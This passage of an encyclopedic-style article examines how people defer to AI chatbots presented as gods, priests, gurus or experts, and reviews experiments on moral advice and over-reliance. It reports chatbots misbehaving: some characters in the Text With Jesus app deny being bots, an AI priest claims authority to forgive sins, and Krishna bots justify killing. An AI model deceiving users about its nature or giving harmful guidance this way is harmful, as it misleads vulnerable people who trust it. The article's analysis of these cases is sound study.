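# Deference to AI systems presented as spiritual, moral or expert authorities

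## What deference to an AI system is and which systems invite it

Deference to an AI system means accepting a claim or following advice largely because an AI system gave it. People have long deferred to priests, elders, doctors and lawyers. They can now ask software the same questions, such as whether a dead relative is at peace, whether to leave a marriage or what a lump might be. Shipley (2026), in *The Guru in Your Pocket*, describes people asking chatbots how to cope with grief and why suffering occurs, and cites a Pew survey in which about one in ten American adults reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice. Some of these systems are general-purpose chatbots, while others are given a religious title, a robe or the name of a famous teacher. In an interview with the University of Michigan (2023), Webb Keane said that he and the Yale law professor Scott Shapiro had coined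 the term "godbots" for religious chatbots.

Anyone assessing such a system can start by recording what authority its maker claims for it, then measure how far users defer to it and find out why. They can then judge whether the deference is justified and decide which legal category applies. Finally, they can change the system and measure deference again.

### Deference, reasons, agreement and tools

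Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, take their account of deference from philosophy. A person who defers to a trusted or authoritative source treats the fact that the source says something as a reason to believe it. In their example, a physicist teaches that matter has more than four phases. Hardly anyone in the audience has verified that a Bose-Einstein condensate exists, but they believe the physicist because the physicist seems to know.

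Attending to reasons means changing your mind because you judge the reasons offered to be good. Landes and colleagues imagine a friend who advises you against buying a flashy downhill mountain bike. The friend is no expert on bicycles, but points out that you only want to ride five flat, paved miles to work, and that this bike would be slow, uncomfortable and expensive. You can see for yourself that this is true, and it would be just as true if somebody you distrust had said it.

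Most real cases mix the two. You might drop the bike partly because of the argument and partly because this friend is usually right. Philosophers call this partial deference, but they disagree about whether it counts as deference, since some reserve the term for testimony that overrides all competing evidence. Landes and colleagues count it when the testimony gets considerable weight, and the "largely" in the definition above follows them. Because mixed cases are so common, a yes-or-no survey question ("did you just trust the chatbot?") will misclassify a lot of people.

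Agreement with a chatbot is easily mistaken for deference to it. A man who has already decided to apologise to his brother might ask a chatbot what to do and be told to apologise. He may quote the advice for weeks, but it did not change his mind. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, makes such cases common. An observer cannot distinguish his agreement from deference unless someone recorded his opinion before he asked.

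A person can also use a system as a tool, as a reader uses a library catalogue to find a book and then judges the book for herself. The catalogue's output plays no part in what she believes about the subject. Matthew Harvey Sanders, the founder of the Catholic question-answering service Magisterium AI, makes this comparison. According to Catholic Stand's *“Magisterium” is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT*, he holds that its users seek "communion" with software no more than a scholar seeks it with a card catalogue. That seems right for a user who opens the documents that the service cites. But a user who stops at the answer is relying on the software's account of those documents, so the same product can be a tool for one person and an authority for another.

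Two customer reviews in the app store listing for Magisterium AI show how hard it is to tell from the outside whether a user is deferring. One reviewer, a lifelong Catholic who had never understood the intercession of the saints, wrote that the answers were nuanced and insightful and "changed my thinking". He sounds as if he weighed the reasons, but he would probably have written much the same if he had simply trusted the source. Another had been looking up things he already knew, "as a controlled test", to check whether the system deserved deference before he gave it any.

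### Claimed and granted authority

A system has claimed authority when its maker presents it as an authority through its name, title, appearance, sources or marketing. It has granted authority when a user treats it as one, whether or not the maker presented it that way.

Users can treat an AI system as an authority even when nobody has presented it as one. Bharath (2026), in *Need spiritual guidance?*, describes a family in Chennai whose 27-year-old relative died in a car crash. A prominent guru told the young woman's mother that this was the work of karma and a chance to connect with her inner nature. The family found that cruel and turned to ChatGPT, which has no religious title. The dead woman's aunt said it was easier to get "answers and peace of mind" there because it did not judge them. In Religion News Service's *How Deepak Chopra's AI spirituality is hijacking spiritual hunger*, the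 religion professor Liz Bucar recounts *Rolling Stone*'s reporting on chatbot users, including a man who believed that the AI was God. Users can also ask a system to act as an expert. Prabhakaran (2024) quotes the self-help author Deepak Chopra recommending prompts such as "Talk to me as if you are a trained psychologist".

A chatbot presented as a spiritual authority can also fail to win deference. In a 2026 Asia Times article written with Chris Shannahan, Adam Fenton of Coventry University describes asking a church's "Apostle Stephen" chatbot for details of congregations in Coventry. The bot first asked for his name, email and phone number. When he declined, it led him through a prayer for salvation and then asked for his phone number again. Fenton compares it to a telesales agent.

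Researchers do not always distinguish a system's claim to authority from the authority users grant it. *God(bots) and Authority* (Davis, Cotter and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition of spiritual authority that combines a system's claim to legitimacy with the chance that a user makes life choices in accordance with it. Combining them does little harm in a survey of apps, but an assessor needs to examine them separately, because the product page shows what a system claims, and only users' actions show whether they grant it authority.

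### What makers claim, and which cues carry the claim

Makers claim three kinds of authority for their AI systems. Spiritual authority is standing to speak for a god, a scripture or a tradition. Moral authority is standing to say what is right, and expert authority is standing based on knowledge of a field. Davis and colleagues searched the web and the two big app stores for religious and spiritual chatbots. They found that makers frame them as assistants (tools to use), avatars (mentors who embody a particular figure) or angels (beings with access to higher knowledge). The findings are preliminary and the categories overlap, but they give a rough scale of how much authority a maker is claiming.

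GitaGPT is near the top of that scale. It is named after the Bhagavad Gita, the Hindu scripture in which the god Krishna counsels a warrior, and its AI avatars of Krishna give users advice. Its founder, Vikas Sahu, uses the modest label "AI spiritual companion", but he also told Bharath that he trusts it because it rests on the word of God: "How could Krishna steer anyone wrong?" An article in The Spectator states the worry: "When God asks you to do something, you don't say no." A system that speaks in the first person as a god can give advice without the reasons a friend would have to give when advising against a bike.

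Users can also learn very little from the voice about where the words come from. The makers of a different product, "Talk to Krishna", are unusually frank about this. They explain in Gita Daily's *Can an AI be a Spiritual Companion?* that each message goes to a general Google model with one system prompt, the standing instruction that sets a model's role. The software doesn't look up verses or commentary. A user who believes she is hearing the Gita is hearing a general chatbot that has been told to play a role. GitaGPT may work differently, and an assessor would have to ask how it is built.

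Apostle Stephen has the backing of a religious body, which most godbots lack. The Redeemed Christian Church of God, a Pentecostal church that began in Nigeria and claims almost nine million members, launched it in February 2025. The church calls it an "Intelligent Virtual Apostle" and a "Digital Missionary" on its *Apostle Stephen* page. Religion Unplugged's *God In The Algorithm* reports that the bot introduces itself by name and in the first person. It is based on the church's doctrines and the teachings of its pastor, E. A. Adeboye. Fenton and Shannahan class it with the "virtual assistants" that faith groups put on their websites, and see more danger in bots that serve as unofficial spiritual guides. That classification is doubtful, because the church's *Learn More About Stephen* page offers guidance on addictions, fears, sex and marriage, and "mental & general health", and invites people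 in distress to talk to the bot.

Digital Deepak's claim to authority rests on a living person, Deepak Chopra. He launched this "digital twin" in 2024, and Fortune (2024) reported that it had learned from his video library and more than 90 books. "You can ask it anything", he told the magazine, giving the example of how to get to sleep tonight. It has an AI-generated voice, and A Lotus in the Mud described plans for a hologram that would make it "even more immersive and authoritative". Bucar tried the version that Chopra released in November 2025, which cost 50 cents for half an hour or $10 a month. Chopra writes that AI can serve as a guru, and gurus traditionally have obligations to their students, so she asked the bot what it owed her. It replied that it was not a guru in the traditional sense. When she asked about Chopra's own conduct, it referred her to her "discernment". The bot is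 marketed as an authority, but its replies disclaimed that role when she asked what it involved.

Sadhguru, the Indian guru Jaggi Vasudev, has a similar product. His Miracle of the Mind app includes an AI feature that answers from a database of his teachings. A Los Angeles company is also building a three-dimensional avatar of him to talk with devotees in several languages. Bharath reports that visitors to a festival in March 2026 took selfies with an earlier hologram of him. The cues are again a famous name, a likeness and a curated body of texts.

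Researchers at the University of Texas trained a system on more than 1,000 hours of lectures by Swami Sarvapriyananda, a Hindu monk in New York, and invited him to try it. He told Religion News Service that it performed very well and could point him to the video and minute in which he had said something. But he would not call it a guru, because "the teacher embodies the teaching". If he is right, a good archive supports the claim that a bot reports a teacher's words accurately, but adds no support to the claim that the bot is a teacher.

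AI-generated clergy on social media have no archive or institution behind them, so their authority rests almost entirely on appearance. Yang Mun is an AI-generated elderly monk in an orange robe who sits in temples and gardens, calls viewers "my child" and has 2.5 million followers on one Instagram account. EBU Spotlight's *Yang Mun* investigation traced the videos to Google's AI software. The posts carry a small "AI info" tag that could equally mean a retouched photograph. On the website, which sells e-books for up to $50, the answer to "Is Yang Mun real?" is "Yes". Rabbi Goldman, who has a long beard and wears a black hat and coat, gathered 1.5 million followers with videos that repackaged an antisemitic stereotype about money and steered viewers to a $9 guide. The account has since disappeared from Meta's platforms. Other AI-generated clergy are made to teach, such as Phra Maha AI, a virtual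 monk from Thailand who explains Buddhism on social media (Columbia News Service, 2026).

AI characters like Yang Mun pose a measurement problem that chatbots mostly do not. Saahera Ashraf, a Toronto woman who saved several of his posts, thought he looked like the elderly teacher he claimed to be. Followers like her believe they are deferring to a man, so a survey that asks whether they trust AI will miss that deference.

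The best-documented case is Father Justin, an AI priest that the apologetics organisation Catholic Answers put on its website, Catholic.com, in April 2024. The organisation's president, Christopher Check, said in a statement in Catholic Review that they had chosen the character "to convey a quality of knowledge and authority". The bearded figure wore clerical dress, sat overlooking the Basilica of St Francis in Assisi and addressed users as "my child". Catholic Answers first planned a Franciscan friar. Its chief operating officer, Jon Sorensen, told The Pillar that they settled on a parish priest because parish priests are more common and don't favour any particular spirituality. He also said that they had tested the character with thousands of people over six months and "put disclaimers all over it".

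The character heard a Pillar journalist's confession, recited the words of absolution and set a penance. It also said that a baby could be baptised with Gatorade in an emergency. When an OSV News (2024) reporter asked whether it could forgive sins, it answered that as a Catholic priest it had that authority, but when the reporter asked it to hear a confession, it refused and recommended a local church. OSV News dates the launch to 23 April and the loss of the title to 24 April (The Pillar dates the launch a day earlier). "Justin" soon reappeared in a button-down shirt, and Fenton and Shannahan report that as a "lay theologian" he now receives tens of thousands of questions a day.

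Catholic Answers could remove the collar and title in about a day because they were a layer on top of the language model. The Gatorade answer came from the model, so removing the collar and title did not fix it. An assessor should therefore record a system's claim to authority separately from the quality of its answers.

Disclaimers need the same care, because the persona can contradict them. The maker of Text With Jesus, a paid app, states clearly that it uses AI, yet Digital Watch's *Virtual Jesus app ignites debate among believers worldwide* reports that some of its characters deny being bots when users ask. Shaykh AI, which draws on the teachings of a Sufi teacher in Vancouver, does better. It describes itself as a "compassionate Sufi guide" but immediately adds that it is neither human nor a spiritual authority. To find such contradictions, someone has to ask the bot what it is in several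 ways, preferably during an emotional conversation, because reading the terms of service is not enough.

Few of these products claim moral authority alone. Keane recalls that bots for moral advice appeared very soon after ChatGPT and that only some were explicitly religious. The religious ones show the danger most clearly. The Canadian broadcaster CBC found that several Krishna bots consistently said it was acceptable to kill someone if that was one's *dharma*, or duty, and Fenton and Shannahan got similar justifications of violence in their trials. Such instructions carry moral force because they are presented as the god's words. Tabla reports that Sahu added safeguards to GitaGPT after early versions made controversial statements in Krishna's voice. In Digital Watch's *Church leaders question who should guide moral answers*, Sanders warns against treating machines as moral authorities without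 grounding in Church teaching, a qualification that leaves room for his own product.

That product, Magisterium AI, is presented as something closer to an expert than a priest or saint. Its maker, Longbeard, calls it an "answer engine" that gives cited answers from more than 28,000 Church documents, and promises "full alignment with Church teaching". The name still suggests religious authority, since *magisterium* is the Latin term for the Church's authority to teach, as Religion News Service notes. Its ties to Church scholars and institutions add to that impression. A priest and bioethics professor who sits on its scholarly advisory board discussed the pope's encyclical on AI in On Point's *Why the pope wants to 'disarm' AI*, and the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome hosted an event on its theological uses. An advantage of an expert's claim is that outsiders can check it. *Magisterium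 AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education* (Ang, 2025) put three hard theological questions to the system and found the answers nuanced on the whole, though sometimes drawn from a narrow range of sources.

A system presented as a spiritual authority can also claim medical expertise. One of Yang Mun's videos tells people with back and hip pain to drink coconut water, olive oil and lime juice for three days. "This is not Buddhist at all", said Nikki Mirghafori, a Buddhist teacher and AI scientist, when she came across it. An assessor who classifies a system as spiritual without checking which subjects it advises on will miss the medical advice.

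### Weight on advice and over-reliance

Studies of advice often express a person's response as a fraction. Weight on advice is how far the person moves from a first answer towards the advice, as a share of the distance between them:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a tenant estimates that her landlord owes her $40. A chatbot says $80, and she settles on $60. She has moved $20 of the $40 between her estimate and the chatbot's, so the weight is 0.5. It would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it outright. It would fall below 0 if she moved away from the advice, or rise above 1 if she moved past it. When the advice equals the first answer, the weight is undefined because the denominator is zero. This happens with the man who had already decided to apologise, because the chatbot agrees with him.

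The number measures influence of every kind, so a tenant who checked the chatbot's arithmetic and found it sound scores the same as one who simply believed it. It also doesn't measure whether the advice was good. The tenant's move to $60 has a weight of 0.5 whatever the landlord really owes, but it cut her error from $35 to $15 if he owes $75 and tripled it from $5 to $15 if he owes $45.

Over-reliance, which means following a system's advice when the advice is wrong, therefore needs its own measure. The simplest is the share of wrong answers that users follow. If a system is right on eight questions out of ten, a user who adopts every answer gives its advice an average weight of 1.0, and a user who rejects only the two wrong answers gives it an average weight of 0.8. These averages are close, but the first user followed both wrong answers and the second followed neither. The better the system,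 the rarer its wrong answers and the less they affect the average, so a test has to include enough of them on purpose.

To measure over-reliance on a chatbot, researchers also have to know which of its answers are wrong. Catholic doctrine determines whether Gatorade can be used for a baptism, so they can check a religious chatbot's answers to such questions. They can't do the same when a widow asks whether her dead husband has forgiven her, because they have no comparable way to establish the right answer.

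### Three invented test systems

No company makes the three systems that follow. They are inventions, and they give each later step of the assessment something to work on.

The deity chatbot is a paid app that speaks as a god. Its maker markets it to bereaved people. A typical user asks whether her husband is at peace, then what he would want her to do with the house. The maker claims about as much authority as possible, and many of the answers are impossible to check.

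A general assistant is a chatbot whose maker claims no authority for it, so any authority it has comes from its users. They still ask it for moral advice, such as whether to report a colleague who has been falsifying his expenses or whether it is wrong to move a parent into a care home.

A user with chest pain might ask an app presented as a doctor whether it can wait until Monday. Many medical questions like this have right answers, so an assessor can measure over-reliance directly by counting how many users would stay home when the app wrongly tells them to.

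## Measuring deference to moral advice

Over-reliance on the general assistant's moral advice is hard to measure because there is often no authoritative answer to check it against. No reference book settles, for example, whether you should report a colleague who has been falsifying his expenses. An assessor can still measure whether the advice changes people's answers, and can vary one feature of the advice at a time to find out what changed them. Psychologists have mostly varied the named source of the advice, the adviser's past performance and the reasons given.

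In a dilemma that Landes and colleagues used, a man agrees to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then discovers that he could get $300 for it online. An adviser recommends taking the $300, because the extra money would be useful and the uncle will probably understand. If a reader is responding to those reasons, her answer should shift by about the same amount whoever gives them, and by much less if the adviser leaves them out. If she is deferring, her answer should depend heavily on the adviser's identity and track record, and little on whether the adviser gives reasons. Most real cases mix the two, so the experiments compare the average answers of groups rather than trying to sort individuals into types.

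### Changing the adviser

Landes and colleagues first tested the effect of the adviser's name. They gave 189 people in the UK six everyday dilemmas, including the laptop and a choice between a birthday party and a favourite band's concert. Each dilemma came with four sentences of advice, all written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some participants read that the adviser was ChatGPT, and others that it was "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". The advice argued for either the altruistic option (keep the promise to the uncle) or the egoistic one (take the $300). Participants then marked what should be done on a slider from −50 (egoistic) to 50 (altruistic).

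People who read egoistic advice answered about 13 points more egoistically than people who read altruistic advice, and the name attached to the advice made no significant difference. But the study had only 189 participants, and a rough calculation from the published statistics suggests it could have missed a difference of about ten points in how persuasive the two names made the advice, which is most of the 13-point effect. Participants also gave no answer before reading the advice, so the study compares groups and can't show how much any one person's answer changed.

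The next study collected the first answer that had been missing and compared advisers that differed much more. Its 490 participants answered either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car, then tried "AdviceAI", which the researchers said they were developing. It was actually GPT-4o, instructed to give some participants very useful advice and others advice that only looked useful. When one participant asked the bad version how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. After three exchanges with AdviceAI, all participants saw the sensible advice from the earlier study, presented as AdviceAI's own, and answered the dilemma again.

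Participants noticed the difference, rating the good version's advice at 38 and the bad version's at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50. But the bad record hardly changed how much the advice influenced them. According to the coefficients in the published model, egoistic advice moved answers 17.6 points towards the egoistic option whether AdviceAI had been sensible or absurd. Altruistic advice moved them about 6 points after sensible exchanges and 11 after absurd ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

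The study's headline figure of 18.5 points on the 100-point scale is the average size of the shift in either direction, so it includes people who moved away from the advice. Net movement towards the advice works out at about 13 points.

The choice of measure can reverse a finding. Egoistic advice produced a larger average change than altruistic advice, 22.2 points against 14.8, which is one reason the researchers used only egoistic advice in their third study. But participants in that study started at about 25 on the slider, well toward the altruistic end. If the participants in this comparison started there too, egoistic advice could move them up to 75 points and altruistic advice only 25. If the end of the slider is taken as the adviser's recommendation, the weight on advice is roughly 0.23 for egoistic advice (17.6 / 75) and 0.35 for altruistic advice (8.8 / 25). Both figures are crude,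 since they use group averages and the advice never named a number, but they suggest that assessors should report starting points along with shifts.

In *What Should (A)I Do?*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff (2026) reports four more experiments, none of which showed a meaningful difference between AI and human advisers. In one, people got advice from an AI and a human at the same time. When the advice conflicted, participants went by what it said and how helpful it seemed, not who gave it. In another, people decided first and then read the advice, and were much less likely to stick to their choice if the advice opposed it. In nine dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others, advice to respect a moral rule reliably changed decisions, while advice to maximise the good had little effect.

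These results suggest that the named source of everyday moral advice matters less than one might expect. But many people would consider both a philosopher and ChatGPT worth hearing, so a test that swaps one for the other can't show how people respond to an adviser who has no standing or one who claims to be a god.

### Removing the reasons

In their third study, Landes and colleagues kept the adviser the same and varied its reasons. All 663 participants got egoistic advice from the good version of AdviceAI. One group read the advice from the earlier studies, which gave plausible reasons: $300 was a fair market opportunity, the extra $100 could go towards future tech upgrades, and the uncle would probably see a smart financial move. A second group read a bare recommendation to sell for more money, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to match the length. The third group read absurd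 reasons, including that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200, and that alien observers monitor the internet for fair laptop sales.

| Reasons given with the egoistic advice | Average change in the answer |
|---|---|
| Plausible | About 10 points towards the advice |
| None | 6.9 points towards the advice |
| Absurd | 6.9 points away from the advice |

The paper gives the figures for no reasons and for absurd reasons directly. The figure for plausible reasons follows from its statement that the first two groups together went from 25.3 to 16.9. The difference between those two groups was not statistically significant, and Landes and colleagues conclude that people were deferring. They propose that people check that advice contains nothing obviously wrong and then give weight to the recommendation itself, a rule of thumb they call "seems good enough". The movement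 away from absurd advice fits this account, but they had not predicted it and advise caution about it.

The influence was also modest, and most people kept most of their original opinion. Across the plausible and bare advice, people moved 8.4 of the roughly 75 points between their first answer and the egoistic end of the slider, which gives the advice a weight of about 0.11.

Participants were poor judges of what had influenced them. Those who read plausible reasons were more likely to say the reasons had made them rethink, but their answers did not move significantly further than those of participants who got no reasons. Most participants also denied that AdviceAI's recommendation was in itself a reason to change their answer. Users will probably say no if an assessor asks whether they deferred.

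An earlier German study, published by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl in 2023, found the same pattern using the footbridge version of the trolley problem. In this dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you push a stranger off a bridge into its path. Participants read a ChatGPT answer that argued for or against sacrificing one life to save five. When the answer was attributed to ChatGPT, 63% of those who read advice in favour thought it right to push the stranger, compared with 25% of those who read advice against. When it was attributed to a "moral advisor", the figures were 72% and 17%.

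Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) reported their follow-up in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, whose published version is titled *Justification optional*. They ran it in May 2023 with 1,269 people in the United States, reusing two of the earlier ChatGPT answers. Half the participants read the whole answer, and the other half read only the sentence that gave the advice.

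| Name on the advice | Argument included | Thought pushing right after advice for it | Thought pushing right after advice against it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

Removing the argument did not weaken the advice under either name, and if anything, ChatGPT's advice was slightly more effective without it. These gaps are much larger than the shifts in the laptop dilemma, but the two can't be compared directly because participants here gave a single yes-or-no answer, and Krügel and colleagues excluded anyone who couldn't correctly recall both the adviser and the advice.

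The table also gives some reason to think the name matters. When the advice came with an argument, the gap was 14 points smaller under ChatGPT's name than under the moral advisor's, and in the 2023 study it was 17 points smaller. Krügel and colleagues tested advice for and advice against separately and found no significant difference, but because the reduction appeared twice, it is still worth running a test designed to detect it.

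ChatGPT's answers to the footbridge question have changed since then. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) tested GPT-4o on it 1,000 times, and the answer was no 89% of the time and never yes. For the smaller reasoning model o1-mini, 40% of responses were yes, 19% were no and 33% were refusals. Two people who consult different models may therefore get opposite advice on the same dilemma, and the experiments suggest that both would tend to follow it.

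### Does equal persuasion without reasons prove deference?

Finding that advice works as well without reasons as with them does not establish that people are deferring. The inference has several gaps, one of which is statistical, since a study can find no significant difference even when a difference exists. In the third laptop study, plausible reasons added about 3 points, with a margin of error, roughly calculated from the published statistics, from −1 to 7. At the top of that range, reasons would double the effect of a bare recommendation.

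The reasons may also have been poor. In the study with the philosopher's name, participants rated the quality of the egoistic advice at 39 out of 100 and the altruistic advice at 79. The researchers then used the egoistic texts as the "good reasons" when they compared good reasons with none. Readers who weigh reasons carefully and find them weak won't change their views much, so we would expect roughly the same result if participants were attending to the reasons. Repeating the comparison with altruistic advice would be a fairer test, provided that participants didn't start so close to the altruistic end that they had no room to move.

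Anchoring is another possible explanation. People's estimates tend to move towards a value they have just seen, even an arbitrary one, and a recommendation to sell online draws attention to one end of the slider. The absurd advice recommended the same option, and so set the same anchor, but people moved away from it. This suggests that anchoring isn't the full explanation, though it could account for part of the movement in the other groups. Researchers could measure how much by comparing advice with a suggestion that participants know to be arbitrary, much as Hütter and Fiedler compared advice with arbitrary anchors in a 2019 paper that Krügel and colleagues cite.

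Participants might also have been complying with the experimenter. They answered a question, read some advice and then answered the same question again, which strongly hinted that the researchers expected a change. Compliance would explain why it hardly mattered whether the advice came from ChatGPT, a philosopher or an interpretive dance enthusiast, since participants would have been trying to please the researcher in every case. It fits slightly less well with the participants who said the advice had not influenced them, because someone eager to please might have said that it had. The third laptop study did not include a group that answered twice with no advice in between, which would have shown how much answers drift on their own.

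Participants may have supplied the reasons themselves, and this is the hardest explanation to rule out. Anyone who reads that an uncle has offered $200 and a website $300 can work out the case for the website. A bare recommendation to take the money may prompt readers to look for that case in the dilemma, and the restatement that followed the recommendation repeated the better price. A person who thinks "it is another hundred dollars" is considering a reason the adviser never stated. The trolley problem has the same weakness, because the question includes "five lives against one". Researchers could avoid this by using dilemmas that depend on facts the participants don't have, or by asking people to list their reasons before and after the advice.

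Landes and colleagues did not test an adviser that had an absurd record and also gave no reasons. Testing one would help to settle whether people were deferring. In the final test, the adviser with the absurd record always gave plausible reasons, so people could ignore its record and judge the argument. The adviser that gave no reasons always had a good record, which people could rely on instead. Suppose an adviser that had recommended potted plants then told people, without explanation, to sell the laptop online. If they followed this advice as readily as they would a sensible adviser's, they would be responding to the suggestion itself and hardly deferring to the adviser. If they followed it much less, that would be good evidence of deference.

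Until someone runs that comparison, the experiments support only the narrower conclusion that a recommendation can shift people's moral judgements even when the adviser offers no argument. Deference is probably part of the explanation, but the existing figures don't show how large a part.

### Why liking advice differs from following it

Other studies measure what people think of AI moral advice. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, adapted Alan Turing's test of whether people can distinguish a machine from a human. Their 286 American participants read ten pairs of short passages that explained why an act, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 had written one passage in each pair, and a student on an introductory philosophy course had written the other. Without knowing this, participants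 judged which passage was more intelligent, trustworthy, fair and so on.

Participants preferred GPT-4's passages to the student's on most counts. The typical participant chose GPT-4's passage as the more intelligent in about three more of the ten pairs than the student's. GPT-4's passages had no clear advantage in compassion. Once participants learned that a computer had written one passage in each pair, 80% of them identified that passage correctly more than half the time. They were also rather unwilling to ask an AI for moral advice, and rated their willingness at an average of 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

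The students were not professional ethicists, although the researchers had picked the best of 68 sets of answers. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, also argues that participants were responding to style. The passages were verdicts on obvious wrongs like robbery or on breaches of convention like eating with one's fingers in a restaurant, not answers to people asking for help with a decision.

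Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Scientific American reported that 900 online raters found the model's advice "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct" than his. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) note in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns. For their own comparison with Appiah, they used only columns published after the release of their model, GPT-4. They also showed the model one of his replies so that its style would be similar.

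The raters included academics, four pastors, a rabbi, business students and members of the public. Without knowing who had written what, they preferred GPT-4's advice in 57% of their choices. Most of that lead came from the public, who chose GPT-4 59.6% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out chance. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Appiah attributed the result to the model's persuasiveness and its grasp of a "cultural average".

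Meincke and colleagues then divided 642 people into three groups. One group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI for 27% of the dilemmas. People who read both pieces of advice with the authors' names preferred the AI's 47% of the time, and people who read the same advice without names preferred it 54% of the time. The rise from 27% to 47% is poor evidence that exposure to AI guidance makes people trust it more, though Knowledge at Wharton presents the results that way. The first group said whom they would like to hear from, while the others said which piece of advice was more useful, and Meincke and colleagues warn that this might explain the difference. The seven-point drop when names were shown is more reliable, since both of those groups answered the same question about the same texts.

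Other studies also found that people rate advice lower when they know or suspect that it came from an AI. In *Me vs. the machine?*, which covered advice in general, participants rated ChatGPT's advice as less effective and less authentic when it was attributed to ChatGPT than when they believed another online worker had written it. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) found that people agreed less with moral judgements they believed were AI-generated, whether or not they were right about the source. The causation could run either way, because participants may have guessed that a machine made a judgement because they disliked it.

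In experiments that measured both, these ratings did not reliably predict how much people were influenced by the advice. In the study with the philosopher's name, participants rated him as more reliable than ChatGPT (58 against 51 out of 100) but were no more persuaded by him. Krügel and colleagues found that people gave ChatGPT less moral authority than the moral adviser (2.3 against 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 6). They also found that adding an argument made advice seem more plausible but no more influential. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) found the same pattern among 6,896 people in 12 countries, who trusted human moral advisers more but still tended to adjust their judgements towards the AI's advice.

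One reason for the mismatch is that the questions are different. Someone can prefer one of two columns as writing without intending to act on either, or have a low opinion of an adviser and still be unsure enough to be influenced by it. People also give their ratings after they have decided what to do. Krügel and colleagues found that people who had followed ChatGPT's advice rated it more plausible than people who had followed the same words from a moral adviser, and they suspect the first group was justifying a decision already made. That is possible, but the comparison covers only people who chose to follow the advice, and those who follow a chatbot may differ from those who follow a human expert. In either case, a satisfaction survey from the general assistant's maker would be very weak evidence of how far its users defer.

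### When the decision is real

Participants who answer on a slider have no money at stake. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) studied a decision that affected participants' pay. They rolled a die in private and reported the result, and higher numbers paid more. Nobody could detect an individual lie, but honest reports of a fair die average 3.5, so a higher group average is evidence of dishonesty.

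Before reporting, most participants read a short text that encouraged them either to be honest or to claim a high number. People wrote some of these texts and could earn a bonus for persuasive ones. The researchers tuned GPT-J, a small open model, on the human texts and used it to write the rest. Some participants knew whether a person or an AI had written their advice, and others didn't. Another group got no advice.

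Advice to lie made people more dishonest, while advice to be honest had no effect. Both results held equally for human and AI advice, whether or not participants knew the source. The finding extends the laboratory results to decisions that affect people's income, and it is evidence against relying on an "AI" label to protect users.

It is doubtful evidence of deference, however. If people were deferring to the adviser, encouragement to be honest should have worked too, unless hardly anyone was lying to begin with. Only the profitable advice had an effect, which suggests that participants were looking for permission. The same could be true of the general assistant's users. A user who doesn't want to report a friend's false expenses may ignore advice to report them but accept advice to keep quiet. An assessor should therefore record what users stand to gain from each option and test advice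 in both directions.

### Testing the general assistant

An assessor could adapt these methods to the question about the colleague's expenses. Participants would first mark on a 100-point slider how strongly they think the colleague should be reported, then read a recommendation and answer again. Half the recommendations would favour reporting him and half would oppose it, so that any general drift between the two answers cancels out. One group would learn that a coin toss had picked the recommendation, a second would get it from the assistant without reasons, and a third would get it from the assistant with its usual reasons.

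Suppose, as an invented example, that people move an average of 3 points towards a recommendation when it comes from a coin toss, 9 when it comes from an assistant without reasons, and 14 when the assistant gives reasons. The first 3 points come from anchoring, compliance and whatever reasons the suggestion brought to mind. The next 6 depend on the assistant having made the recommendation and are the best estimate of deference, although people may also think harder about a suggestion from an assistant than about one from a coin. The last 5 come from adding reasons, but some of these may also be deference, since a fluent explanation can make an adviser look competent to a reader who never weighs its content. Substituting equally fluent but irrelevant reasons would help separate this deference from the effect of the reasons' content.

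A test like this needs many participants. In the third laptop study, individual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, judging by the published statistics. With that much variation, a study needs about 300 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups, and about 850 per group for a 3-point difference. Landes and colleagues had about 220.

The assessor would also have to run it on the current version of the assistant. The laptop advice came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the trolley advice came from ChatGPT in December 2022. The effect of reasons could change a great deal if newer models give better ones, but the effect of a bare recommendation may not change much, because it contains no argument to improve.

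## Measuring deference to religious and spiritual guidance

Most of the evidence on religious guidance from AI comes from surveys, which can show how many people ask an AI system about God or scripture and how much they say they trust the answers. Surveys can't show whether anyone defers, because measuring deference requires comparing what people do after they get the advice with what they would have done otherwise. A few experiments on religion and AI measure behaviour, but none tests a product like the deity chatbot.

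### What surveys show about use and trust

The largest recent survey is *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) by Barna, a company that studies American Christianity. Barna surveyed 1,514 US adults online in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors a month later. It asked how much they would personally trust AI's advice in various parts of life, and counted those who answered "completely" or "somewhat". It also asked whether people agreed that AI's spiritual advice deserves as much trust as a pastor's.

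| | US adults | Practising Christians | Protestant pastors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would trust AI's advice on growing spiritually | – | 48% | 12% |
| Agree that AI's spiritual advice is as trustworthy as a pastor's | 30% | 34% | – |
| Worry that AI will misinterpret scripture | 74% | 83% | 94% |
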